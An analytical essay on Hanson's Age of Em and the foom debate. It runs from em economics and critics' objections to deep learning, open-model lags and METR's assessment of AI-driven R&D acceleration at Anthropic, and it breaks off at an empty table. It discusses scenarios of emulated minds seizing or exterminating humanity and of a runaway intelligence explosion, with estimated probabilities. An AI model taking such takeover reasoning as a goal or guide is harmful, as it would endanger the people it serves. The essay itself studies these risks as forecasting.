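The cost of running an em is proportional to its speed over a range from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. An em running at a thousand times human speed therefore costs a thousand times as much per calendar hour as one running at human speed, but the same per hour of thought. Hanson expects a thousand times human speed to be typical. Managers and programmers run faster, because one fast manager can track more people and a fast programmer can finish a large system alone.

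Fast ems have to live close together. A person takes roughly a tenth of a second to react, so an em running at a thousand times human speed reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second. Light can travel only 15 kilometres and back in that time, so two such ems must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay. They seldom travel physically, because a one-hour flight would feel like about forty days to them.

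Hanson expects most ems to live in a few enormous cities, partly because virtual meetings remove most of the traffic congestion that limits cities now. The densely packed hardware gives off so much heat that cooling pipes fill about half of each city's volume, perhaps carrying slush in and nearly boiling water out. In his review, *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Baum (2017) thought some of this reasoning strained, since one of Hanson's sources on cities was a news story about the size of Amazon's data centres. Hanson answered in *Baum on Age of Em* that urban economists understand fairly well why people cluster, and that ems would have most of the same reasons.

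Employers copy the best workers they can find, so most ems descend from very few people. All the copies of one person form a clan. Hanson expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages. He told Klein in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that most ems would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". A clan can train one member and then copy that member, so even a long education costs little per worker. Members trust one another more than identical twins do, so clans also borrow money, accept legal liability and bargain over pay for their members.

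"Spurs" do most of the work. These are short-lived copies, like those in Shulman's superorganisms, that finish a task within hours and then end or retire. In Alexander's example, a hospital keeps using copies of one well-rested surgeon, so it never pays for time she spends asleep. According to Hanson, spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever a spur learns is lost when it ends. He expects ems to regard such an ending as something they won't remember, not as death. In 1994 he compared it to being too drunk to remember a party. People who can't see it that way would make poor spurs, so employers would seldom copy them.

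Ems lose their mental flexibility after a few centuries of experience and can no longer compete. They can then retire to a slower speed, which is very cheap. Alexander imagines that running at normal speed costs $100 a year and that an em has $10 in savings earning 1% a year. The ten cents of annual interest would run it at a thousandth of normal speed forever, although it would experience only about a week every twenty years.

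The era lasts a year or two by the calendar, which a typical em experiences as one or two thousand years. Hanson doesn't claim to know what would follow.

### Humans who live on capital

Ordinary humans can't earn wages in this world, because an em can do almost any job for less. But they owned everything the em economy grew from, and Hanson expects their total wealth to rise fast even as their share of the world's wealth falls.

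Suppose a person has $10,000 in a fund that owns a slice of the whole economy, and the economy doubles every month. After a year, the investment is worth 2^12, or 4,096, times as much, which is about $41 million. A person also needs far less savings to live on investment returns, because one month's spending is enough if savings double every month, compared with twenty years' spending at a 5% annual return.

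The calculation assumes that courts still enforce human property rights, that nobody taxes the gains away, and that the fund owns the things that are growing, such as em hardware and the firms that use it. A bond that pays 5% a year would leave its owner with $10,500 in an economy 4,096 times as large. Because Hanson expects the human share of wealth to fall, the average person would do somewhat worse than the fund.

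According to Baum, Hanson wrote that people who own no part of the em economy are "likely to starve". The world would easily be rich enough to prevent this. After twelve doublings, a tax of 0.1% of output would raise about four times the entire output of the pre-em economy. In 1994 Hanson preferred taxing uploads and copies to banning them, and giving the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose, but he noted that political systems have often failed to make such bargains. He also advised people to buy mutual funds and real estate, and to sell shares in their future wages. By 2016 he was saying that everybody should have assets or insurance in advance, because the transition might take only five years once it began.

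Baum doubted that humans would keep their wealth, since ems so much smarter than humans and so keen on profit could trick or threaten them out of it. Hanson replied that less intelligent people have usually kept their wealth, and that retirees hold a great deal today although they are physically and mentally weaker than the young. But these comparisons involve people who think at about the same speed and live under laws that protect nearly everyone. Hanson's better argument is that retired ems would also be slow and rich, so an attack on human property would threaten theirs.

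Caplan objected that because ems run so fast, a small risk per generation would add up quickly. If each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, he wrote, the chance is around 40% per calendar year. That figure requires about a hundred generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed there would be about forty, counting 25 years for each, and the chance would be 18% in one year or 33% in two. That is still alarming, but the calculation assumes the same risk for every generation, and a long-respected law may be safer than a new one. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. After he and Caplan debated the book in October 2016, Hanson wrote in a comment on Econlib (2016) that he had meant to put the chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year at 30% at most.

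In 1994 Hanson compared a revolt by uploads to short people killing all the tall ones. He argued that short people don't do this partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because nobody knows which group would be next. He added that violence is more common between peoples who live apart, and advised full integration. The world he described in 2016 makes integration very hard, since ems live in their own cities and experience a human sentence as an hour or so of waiting. Caplan made much the same point in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. He expected ems to develop a separate identity and social network within a few of their own generations.

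### Whether employers would choose docile workers

Caplan also thought Hanson had exaggerated how human the ems would be. He argued that firms able to copy anyone would choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, which would make talk of ems' love lives and religion silly. He doubted that ems would be conscious, and complained that Hanson gave almost the whole book to them and very little to biological humans. Hanson answered that little happens to humans in so short an era. Caplan found this bizarre, since on Hanson's own account humans become fabulously rich almost overnight.

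Caplan also expected ems to be slaves, whose owners could motivate them with pain. Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. Caplan's counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson noted that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common. He also argued in *The Age of Em* that low wages remove most of the profit from owning an em. If an em earns $1.10 for every dollar of hardware it uses, its owner gains only ten cents. The first scans would destroy the original brain, so unless somebody killed people to scan them, the first people scanned would have to be volunteers, who would want some assurance about how their copies would live.

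Hanson and Caplan tried to settle their disagreement by auditing *The Age of Em*. Caplan checked 23 statements on five random pages and judged the book 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson rescored the same answers as 63% wrong, or 31% if he excluded disagreements that came from Caplan's view of ems as literally robot-like. He said that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots, and asked Caplan for research showing otherwise. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he wrote that Caplan had offered no citation that specifically supported the claim.

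Hanson has the better evidence about today's workers, but some of his other statements are closer to Caplan's view. In 1994 he expected investors to seek out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because those people would be the most likely to repay their loans. He told Fitch that large organisations already reward people who conform, and that this trend would plausibly continue among ems. The two economists seem to disagree mostly about degree, and the answer probably varies by job. A firm may have to tolerate a personality in an inventor that it wouldn't accept in a clerk.

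### Where the competition leads

Alexander liked the book and accepted most of Hanson's account of em society, but thought the process wouldn't stop there. He imagined a battery company that replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a search program, and its chief executive with an algorithm. Its shareholders are banks run by other algorithms, and its customers are lorries that carry raw materials to similar companies. Each step raises profits, and eventually the economy grows without serving anyone. He called this the "Ascended Economy", an idea he drew from the philosopher Nick Land.

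Alexander thought ems would be an early stage of it. Hanson allowed for tweaks that suppress sexual desire, but Alexander expected employers to go much further. They could give every worker the equivalent of a permanent stimulant, or control the part of the brain that produces pleasure, until ems could think of nothing but their task. He wasn't sure what it would mean for such workers to be conscious.

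In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underrated how useful ordinary human habits are. Breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and friendship help people cooperate. He added that an em economy would copy Alexander "pretty much just as he is", because he had a demanding job and also wrote long essays. Hanson offered no long-term assurance, and his reply holds only while the useful and valuable parts of a mind are hard to separate. If a tweak removed something people care about without reducing output, competition would do nothing to preserve it.

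Baum found the case for welcoming this world unpersuasive and possibly dangerous, and noted that Hanson had proposed subsidies to speed its arrival. Hanson said he had tried not to take much of a position on the overall value of the em world. In the book he wrote that ems would mostly find their lives worth living, and asked readers to see the world from the ems' point of view before rejecting it.

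Hanson's scenario also requires ems to arrive well before human-level AI. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years, and they usually said 5–10% of the way to human ability. He concluded that human-level AI was probably centuries off. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside large surveys in which AI researchers gave much earlier dates, and hadn't asked any neuroscientists about emulation. Researchers were then still struggling to simulate a worm with a few hundred neurons. Alexander also complained that in a book full of strange ideas, Hanson mocked only the local intelligence explosion, comparing it to a "super-villain comic book plot".

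McCluskey similarly doubted that ems would live through many centuries of their own time before anyone built AI from scratch. He put the chance of Hanson's scenario at well under 50%, and thought Hanson had said too little about what to do if a huge risk is merely unlikely. The sceptics have been right so far about the order of arrival, since AI systems now do a good deal of skilled work and ems do none.

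## What deep learning did to both sides' assumptions

The AI systems that now do skilled work came from deep learning, which neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had expected to become the leading approach. Deep learning uses large neural networks, made of simple numerical units joined by adjustable connections. A training program feeds the network examples and adjusts the connections until the outputs fit them. A language model, for instance, starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Its developers choose the design and the data, but they don't write its knowledge into it by hand.

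### Hand-entered knowledge and compact insights

In 2008 Hanson thought AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He took this idea from Douglas Lenat, who had concluded from his work on Eurisko that clever architecture was overrated. In "I Heart Cyc" (1 December 2008, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky), Hanson defended Lenat's next project, Cyc. Its team was entering common-sense knowledge by hand, and planned to continue until the program could read, ask questions and learn for itself. Hanson admired how much they had collected and expected other serious AI projects to import it. But he thought Cyc still held only a small fraction of common sense, so it gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

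Yudkowsky thought Cyc's knowledge was almost entirely fake. He suggested replacing every English name in a program with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc would be left with meaningless labels. Hanson replied that people couldn't converse either if someone replaced all their words with random strings, so this was a bad test of the knowledge that conversation needs.

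Five days later, in "Shared AI Wins", Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky asked whether human babies didn't develop in much the same way. Hanson answered that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults then direct their attention and tell them things. He said an AI would need some way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". By "content" he meant anything that helps a mind focus its attention well, not just facts such as the capital of France.

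In a May 2015 application to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, Hanson proposed to study human-level AI as if it were ordinary software. The application appears in George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*. He would assume that AI came from a fairly steady accumulation of tools, that the tools' costs and benefits followed the pattern of existing software, and that nobody dominated the process. He expected this transition to be less abrupt than one to ems (brain emulations), because software can be valuable long before it reaches human level, while half an em is worth very little.

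Yudkowsky expected AI to come from a few deep insights. He wrote in "What I Think, If Not Why" that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and gave the example of Bayes nets, which represent causes and effects as a diagram with probabilities attached. He thought a well-designed mind would need less data and less computation than a human. He expected that a small group of programmers could teach it at first, and that it could later draw on a huge pool of electronic data. If he was right, a small team might need little more than the right ideas.

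Yudkowsky emphatically didn't want to use neural networks. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" he mocked a plan to buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best available networks on it, comparing such plans to hitting the problem with "a really big rock". He accepted that people might build AI without understanding it, and thought that copying the brain or simulating evolution would work eventually. But he objected that builders who didn't understand their AI couldn't predict that it would do anything good.

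In 2008, Yudkowsky considered one possible outcome that looks a lot like what followed. Programmers with only partial insight would create a mind that did many tasks well but couldn't redesign itself. It might already be using huge amounts of hardware, and its programmers might push it fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely and said that if it happened, it would count somewhat against him.

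### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Earlier versions had studied games by human experts, and had used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and learned only by playing against itself. It looked ahead from each position and adjusted the network towards the moves that turned out best. After three days of training, it played at a superhuman level.

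In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. People had spent centuries accumulating knowledge of Go, and DeepMind got a stronger player by discarding all of it. The program also had a simple design and came from one laboratory, whereas he understood Hanson to expect AI to need many specialised parts from many firms. And in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing human players, without improving themselves.

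Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate its own experience, and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. He had lost money betting against AlphaGo, and its progress surprised him too, though he thought it should have surprised Hanson more.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He was sceptical that a few such tools would be enough to do nearly every job in the economy. Most software, he argued, combines simple tools in complicated ways, and its performance depends more on the details than on the overall architecture. He said much the same to AI Impacts in 2019, describing intelligence as having many tools that are not fully general.

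In an earlier exchange about Go, Hanson had compared a Go program to a firm's product and a human-level AI to a whole nation. One innovation can transform a product, but it changes a nation much less because a nation does so many things. He asked for a dataset of software projects that showed AI innovations to be unusually large and general.

A reader of the 2017 reply reasonably objected that AlphaGo Zero wasn't just another tool, because DeepMind had improved it by removing complicated parts. Hanson answered that one program couldn't show much either way. He thought the best evidence would be how complex the strongest and broadest AI systems turned out to be.

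AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can do without human knowledge when it can practise endlessly and the winner is always clear. Few jobs meet those conditions. The language models that followed depended heavily on what people had written.

### Christiano's case for gradual change

By then the main defender of a gradual takeoff was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. If investors would pay a certain sum for an AI that could take over the world, other investors would probably have paid half as much six months earlier for one that was merely very profitable.

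Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, which is gradual only compared with foom. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His argument didn't depend on emulated brains, and it was about continuity over time, whereas Hanson's was mainly about whether one project could leave the others behind.

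Much of Christiano and Yudkowsky's 2021 debate about this concerned chimpanzees. Yudkowsky argued that a fairly small change to an ape's brain had produced a species that could build nuclear reactors, although natural selection had only favoured skills such as making stone tools and outwitting rivals. Christiano answered that evolution had not selected for good engineers, so it could easily have left large improvements unused, whereas AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and would find such improvements early. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to hire any salespeople. Its sales explode when it hires some, but few companies would make that mistake.

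Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that was great at it. AI might first double the speed of AI research, then double it again six months later, and again three months after that. Yudkowsky replied that the mediocre AI might come only five days before the great one. He pointed again to nuclear piles, where a tiny rise in the multiplication factor turns a reaction that dies away into one that grows.

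Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about coding assistants, a more immediate question. OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that wrote computer programs. Christiano thought it was still nearly useless, and expected a series of slightly better assistants to speed up programming a great deal before anything more dramatic happened. Yudkowsky expected jumps in ability. Five years later, AI systems often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is closer to Christiano's prediction, though a new model every few months can be seen as either steady progress or a series of jumps. His prediction about world output is still untested, because output hasn't yet doubled within a four-year or one-year period.

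During these discussions Yudkowsky said that deep learning had scaled up and generalised earlier and faster than the view he had argued to Hanson implied, and that he was surprised by how little architectural complexity it took. By his account, both men had underestimated how fast and how simply AI would advance, and Hanson had been further off. But this also weakened part of Yudkowsky's own case. If more computing power could take AI to human level or beyond without self-improvement, he thought it more plausible that AI would stay at interesting levels short of superintelligence for a while before a foom began.

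### Hanson's "Foom Update"

Hanson reconsidered his position in a May 2022 post, *Foom Update*. He accepted that fairly simple architectures trained on very large datasets were performing impressively on a wide range of tasks. He also accepted that architecture substantially affected their performance, though not obviously more than in most earlier AI systems.

But he saw little support for foom in the new systems, which did basically no self-reflection or self-improvement. Their values were simple and separate from the rest of the system, whereas in the foom scenario an AI's values change unpredictably as it rewrites itself. The best system was not much better than the second or third best. He still thought AI with more than human breadth and ability was "a long way off", and he didn't think the new systems were much evidence about whether it or ems would arrive first.

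A reader suggested that a human-assisted foom might already be under way. Ready-made software kits and faster computers were making it easier for researchers to try new designs, so AI technology was helping to improve AI even though no system was rewriting itself. This objection has grown stronger because AI systems now write most of the leading developers' code and do a growing share of their research. Hanson's point about self-improvement therefore no longer holds in the form he gave it, but his point about close rivals doesn't depend on it.

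### Data, architecture and generality

Hanson was right that AI would need to inherit a great deal of human content. A leading language model trains on thousands of times more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's expectation that a well-designed mind would need less data than a person. But Hanson was wrong about how AI would acquire that content, and the way it learns favours Yudkowsky. Developers gave networks unsorted text and let them find the patterns, rather than building on Cyc. Hanson had called something close to this approach fantasy. Many developers now also train their models by having them practise on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, a method closer to AlphaGo Zero's.

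It is harder to say which side was right about architecture. Most leading models use versions of one design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. It is simple enough to describe in a few pages, and it works for text, images and computer code. Hanson's picture of software built from a great many specialised tools made such a simple, general design seem unlikely. But Yudkowsky had in mind an insight into how intelligence operates, and the transformer's designers didn't work that out first. Much of the later progress came from larger networks, more data and many small engineering improvements.

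In 2017 Hanson proposed testing the matter by the complexity of the strongest broad systems, but that doesn't settle it either. The program that trains a network can be short, but the trained network contains billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky can point to the simple program and Hanson to the detail it produces. Both descriptions are accurate, so neither alone shows that architecture matters more than content.

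The generality of current models clearly supports Yudkowsky's view. In 2008 he said that an AI able to do one demanding human job would also be able to learn many others. By late 2026 the same model can write software, translate, summarise legal documents and prove theorems. Its abilities are uneven, and companies still connect it to search engines, databases and other specialised programs, which partly fits Hanson's idea of an ecology of tools. But the general model can do most of the tasks that Hanson expected to require separate systems.

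### Capital, competitors and dates

The amount of capital going into AI supports Hanson's view, and Christiano's even more. In 2021 Christiano imagined annual spending on AI research rising from roughly $10 billion into the trillions, largely in the hope of future profits. Yudkowsky said his own view all but ruled this out. Companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, much of it in chips and data centres. Although a small research team can still have an important idea, it needs a worldwide supply chain to build a leading model, which fits Hanson's doubts about self-sufficient projects. But high costs also keep out most newcomers, so they don't guarantee that power will be widely distributed.

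The number of competitors favours Hanson so far. Several American companies have models of similar ability, and Chinese developers are some months behind. Hanson, however, described an economy with many more firms. Yudkowsky's scenario also allows years of close competition before one system begins to improve itself too fast for the others to keep up. Today's competition is therefore weak evidence about what would happen then, and the speed at which advances spread between developers matters more than the number of developers.

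Yudkowsky did much better on dates. In 2008 Hanson thought hand-coded AI was many decades away, and he later put human-level AI centuries off. By 2026, AI does a good deal of skilled intellectual work. What counts as human level is still debatable, but an estimate of centuries now looks badly wrong. Hanson had extrapolated from how slowly researchers thought their own fields were moving, and progress then sped up. Yudkowsky had warned against this kind of extrapolation, although he didn't foresee the method that caused the speedup.

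Hanson's expectation that brain emulation would come first has fared no better. In 2022, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* judged it less likely because machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading, and the gap has widened since. But Yudkowsky's alternative, a program whose programmers understood what they were writing, didn't arrive first either.

### What would change their minds

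Hanson has now seen some of the evidence he asked for about simple, general tools. He changed his mind a little about architecture and hardly at all about foom, which is consistent, because his strongest objection was always to the claim that one project would outgrow the rest. He would have to see a single system pull far ahead of its nearest rivals across most of the economy's tasks and stay there to drop that objection, and a new model leading on every test for three months wouldn't be enough.

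Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AI could not improve smoothly past the smartest humans without an intelligence explosion. AI systems already outperform nearly everyone at some kinds of research, but people still direct much of the work on AI itself. If systems came to do AI theory better than the best human researchers, and several developers then continued side by side for years, Yudkowsky would have to give up his account of how a foom begins. Steady progress before that point is consistent with both his view and Hanson's.

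## Whether advances spread or one developer pulls away

Hanson expected rivals to copy a leader's advances before the leader got far ahead, while Yudkowsky expected copying to fail once an AI could improve itself. Researchers can now measure how long copying takes. They have less evidence on self-improvement, partly because the company that gave outsiders the closest look at it kept most of the best evidence secret.

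### The gap in months

The lead has changed hands at least once. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist wrote in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI dominated for a while after introducing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sped up about a year later and took the lead. Google's best model is in the same class.

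Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, trail these companies. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), the American company Thinking Machines and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba each released or previewed such a model within the same five days in July 2026. The models had roughly one to three trillion parameters. Developers can't take back an open-weight model once they release it, so everyone else in the world can use a model at least as good as the best one released.

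Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of ability, found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. It had earlier put the average at three months.

The gap is wider on some skills. In October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The gap was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI institute found a gap of four to seven months in cyber skills.

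The measured gap also depends on whether the benchmark is public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model towards questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

All these figures describe the past. In June 2026, yaroslavvb calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with a score of 51, had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then scored 60, and nobody could know how long an open model would take to reach that score. If the leaders are speeding up and the followers aren't, it will take longer than 3.4 months.

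Prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen fast. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (short pieces of text) between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months. In July 2026, Tunguz found that the median leading open-weight model cost about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% less. Hanson had this kind of spread in mind, where the whole economy benefits soon after the inventor does. But these prices are poor evidence about whether one developer is pulling away, because a company can sell its old model cheaply while keeping a much better one for itself.

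### How advances get out

Advances used to spread mainly through publication, and many still do. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how the model was trained. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, with a paper describing its training. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around then. Knowing that a method exists and works seems to have been a large part of what rivals needed.

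Employees also take knowledge with them when they change companies, and California's courts generally won't enforce contracts that forbid them to join a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in February 2025. The company released a trillion-parameter model 17 months later.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's makers have already paid to discover how to get good answers, so the copy costs much less. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AIs would struggle to share what they had learned because each would form its own internal concepts. Distillation counts against this argument because the new model learns from ordinary text and forms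 its own concepts, without having to read the stronger model's. But a developer can only distill a model it can question, and distillation alone helps it catch up with that model rather than surpass it.

Theft may matter more as the stakes rise. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets about the computing systems the company uses to train its models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that if an American company soon trains an AI able to replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A stolen model gives the thief one generation of ability at once, while a stolen recipe could also help with later generations, but only if the thief has enough computers to use it.

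### What slows the copying

Leading companies now publish much less about their methods, and they use their strongest models internally before outsiders can buy, test or distil them. Published gaps between developers cover only released models. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, its real lead over an open-weight rival with no unreleased models is three months longer than the published gap. Its lead over another large company may not be longer than the published gap, since that company has unreleased models too.

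Computing power spreads less easily than published research. Anyone can read a paper about a three-trillion-parameter model for free, but training one takes a very large number of advanced chips, and the United States has restricted their sale to China for years. Chinese developers partly got round this by renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences meant to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of this overseas computing power.

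Chip curbs and safeguards against distillation may slow Chinese developers considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies, reported that Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but one source said the new chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The source also blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic.

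When a developer releases models less often, its average lag grows by half the increase in the interval between releases. If it releases a model every six months, its newest one is three months old on average. With a yearly cycle the average age is six months, so the average lag grows by three months, and the lag just before a release grows by six. Staggered releases from several developers would reduce this effect. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) put the possible shortfall at up to nine months.

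Z.ai has also found a partial workaround. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. But if the delays to GLM-5.5 are real, some of the followers' earlier speed depended on the leaders, who can partly reduce it.

None of this puts one American company ahead of another, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all buy the restricted chips. The rule seems more likely to produce two blocs with a widening gap between them than a single project with no rivals. That outcome is closer to Hanson's account of the Industrial Revolution, in which Western Europe as a whole gained, not just Britain.

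### METR's look inside Anthropic

If one developer pulls away, an early sign should be AI speeding up that developer's research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, looked for this at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

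METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

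METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reported that AI working entirely by itself couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In the report, the company describes its aim as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. The redactions are also a small piece of evidence about whether advances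 stay with one developer. Anthropic evidently thinks that it knows things its competitors don't, and that they could use that knowledge if they had it. Yudkowsky could cite the first belief as a sign that one developer can pull ahead, and Hanson could cite the second as a sign that advances can spread.

The obvious weakness is that METR studied one company. When it included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Neither explanation establishes whether OpenAI and Google have sped up by as much. Without that comparison, a doubling at Anthropic could be part of a distributed takeoff or the beginning of a local one.

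nostalgebraist raised a different doubt. OpenAI's progress on the same kind of index also roughly doubled, in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much. The likely cause was training models to reason. Anthropic had no such jump until late 2025, so its doubling may be the same one arriving late. Epoch AI likewise found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures and attributed this to reasoning models. METR accepted that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it thought AI was mainly responsible for the pace a year later. If nostalgebraist is right, there is much less self-improvement to explain, and a major advance took about a year to have its full effect at a second leading company. That would be a strikingly slow leak.

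### How much of the research Claude does

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leading" means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

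To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. These ratings aren't neutral, because Claude was rating the contribution of its own model family. If the rater's bias stayed about the same, the rise in automation since February is more believable than the level.

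Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued from this increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, though some colleagues disagreed.

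Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires that the company observe or expect its capabilities to advance at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July. A securities filing at the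 start of November said Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not claim to have observed the required speed-up from current models.

### Whether software alone could run away

Cotra estimated that doubling the rate of progress takes about ten times as much research labour. Capability grows partly because companies train on more chips and partly because they find better methods. If better methods supply between half and two-thirds of the growth, and the growth in chips stays the same, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Finding methods also takes experiments. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, speeding up discovery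 threefold with the same computers takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra put the requirement at four to nine times, then raised it to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

A tenfold increase in labour is remarkable for a company, and so is getting only a doubling from it.

Models of a software-driven explosion ask what happens next if the stock of computers stays fixed and AIs do all the research. The answer depends on a returns parameter, usually written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. (It equals λ/β in the notation used earlier for the growth of efficiency, so r above 1 is the same condition as λ greater than β.)

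If r = 2, each doubling of efficiency needs about 1.4 times as much research as the one before. But after each doubling, the AI researchers run twice as efficiently and do twice as much work per month, so the next doubling takes only 0.7 times as long. If r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much research as the one before and takes 1.35 times as long, even with the faster researchers. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first takes six months.

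| Returns parameter | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
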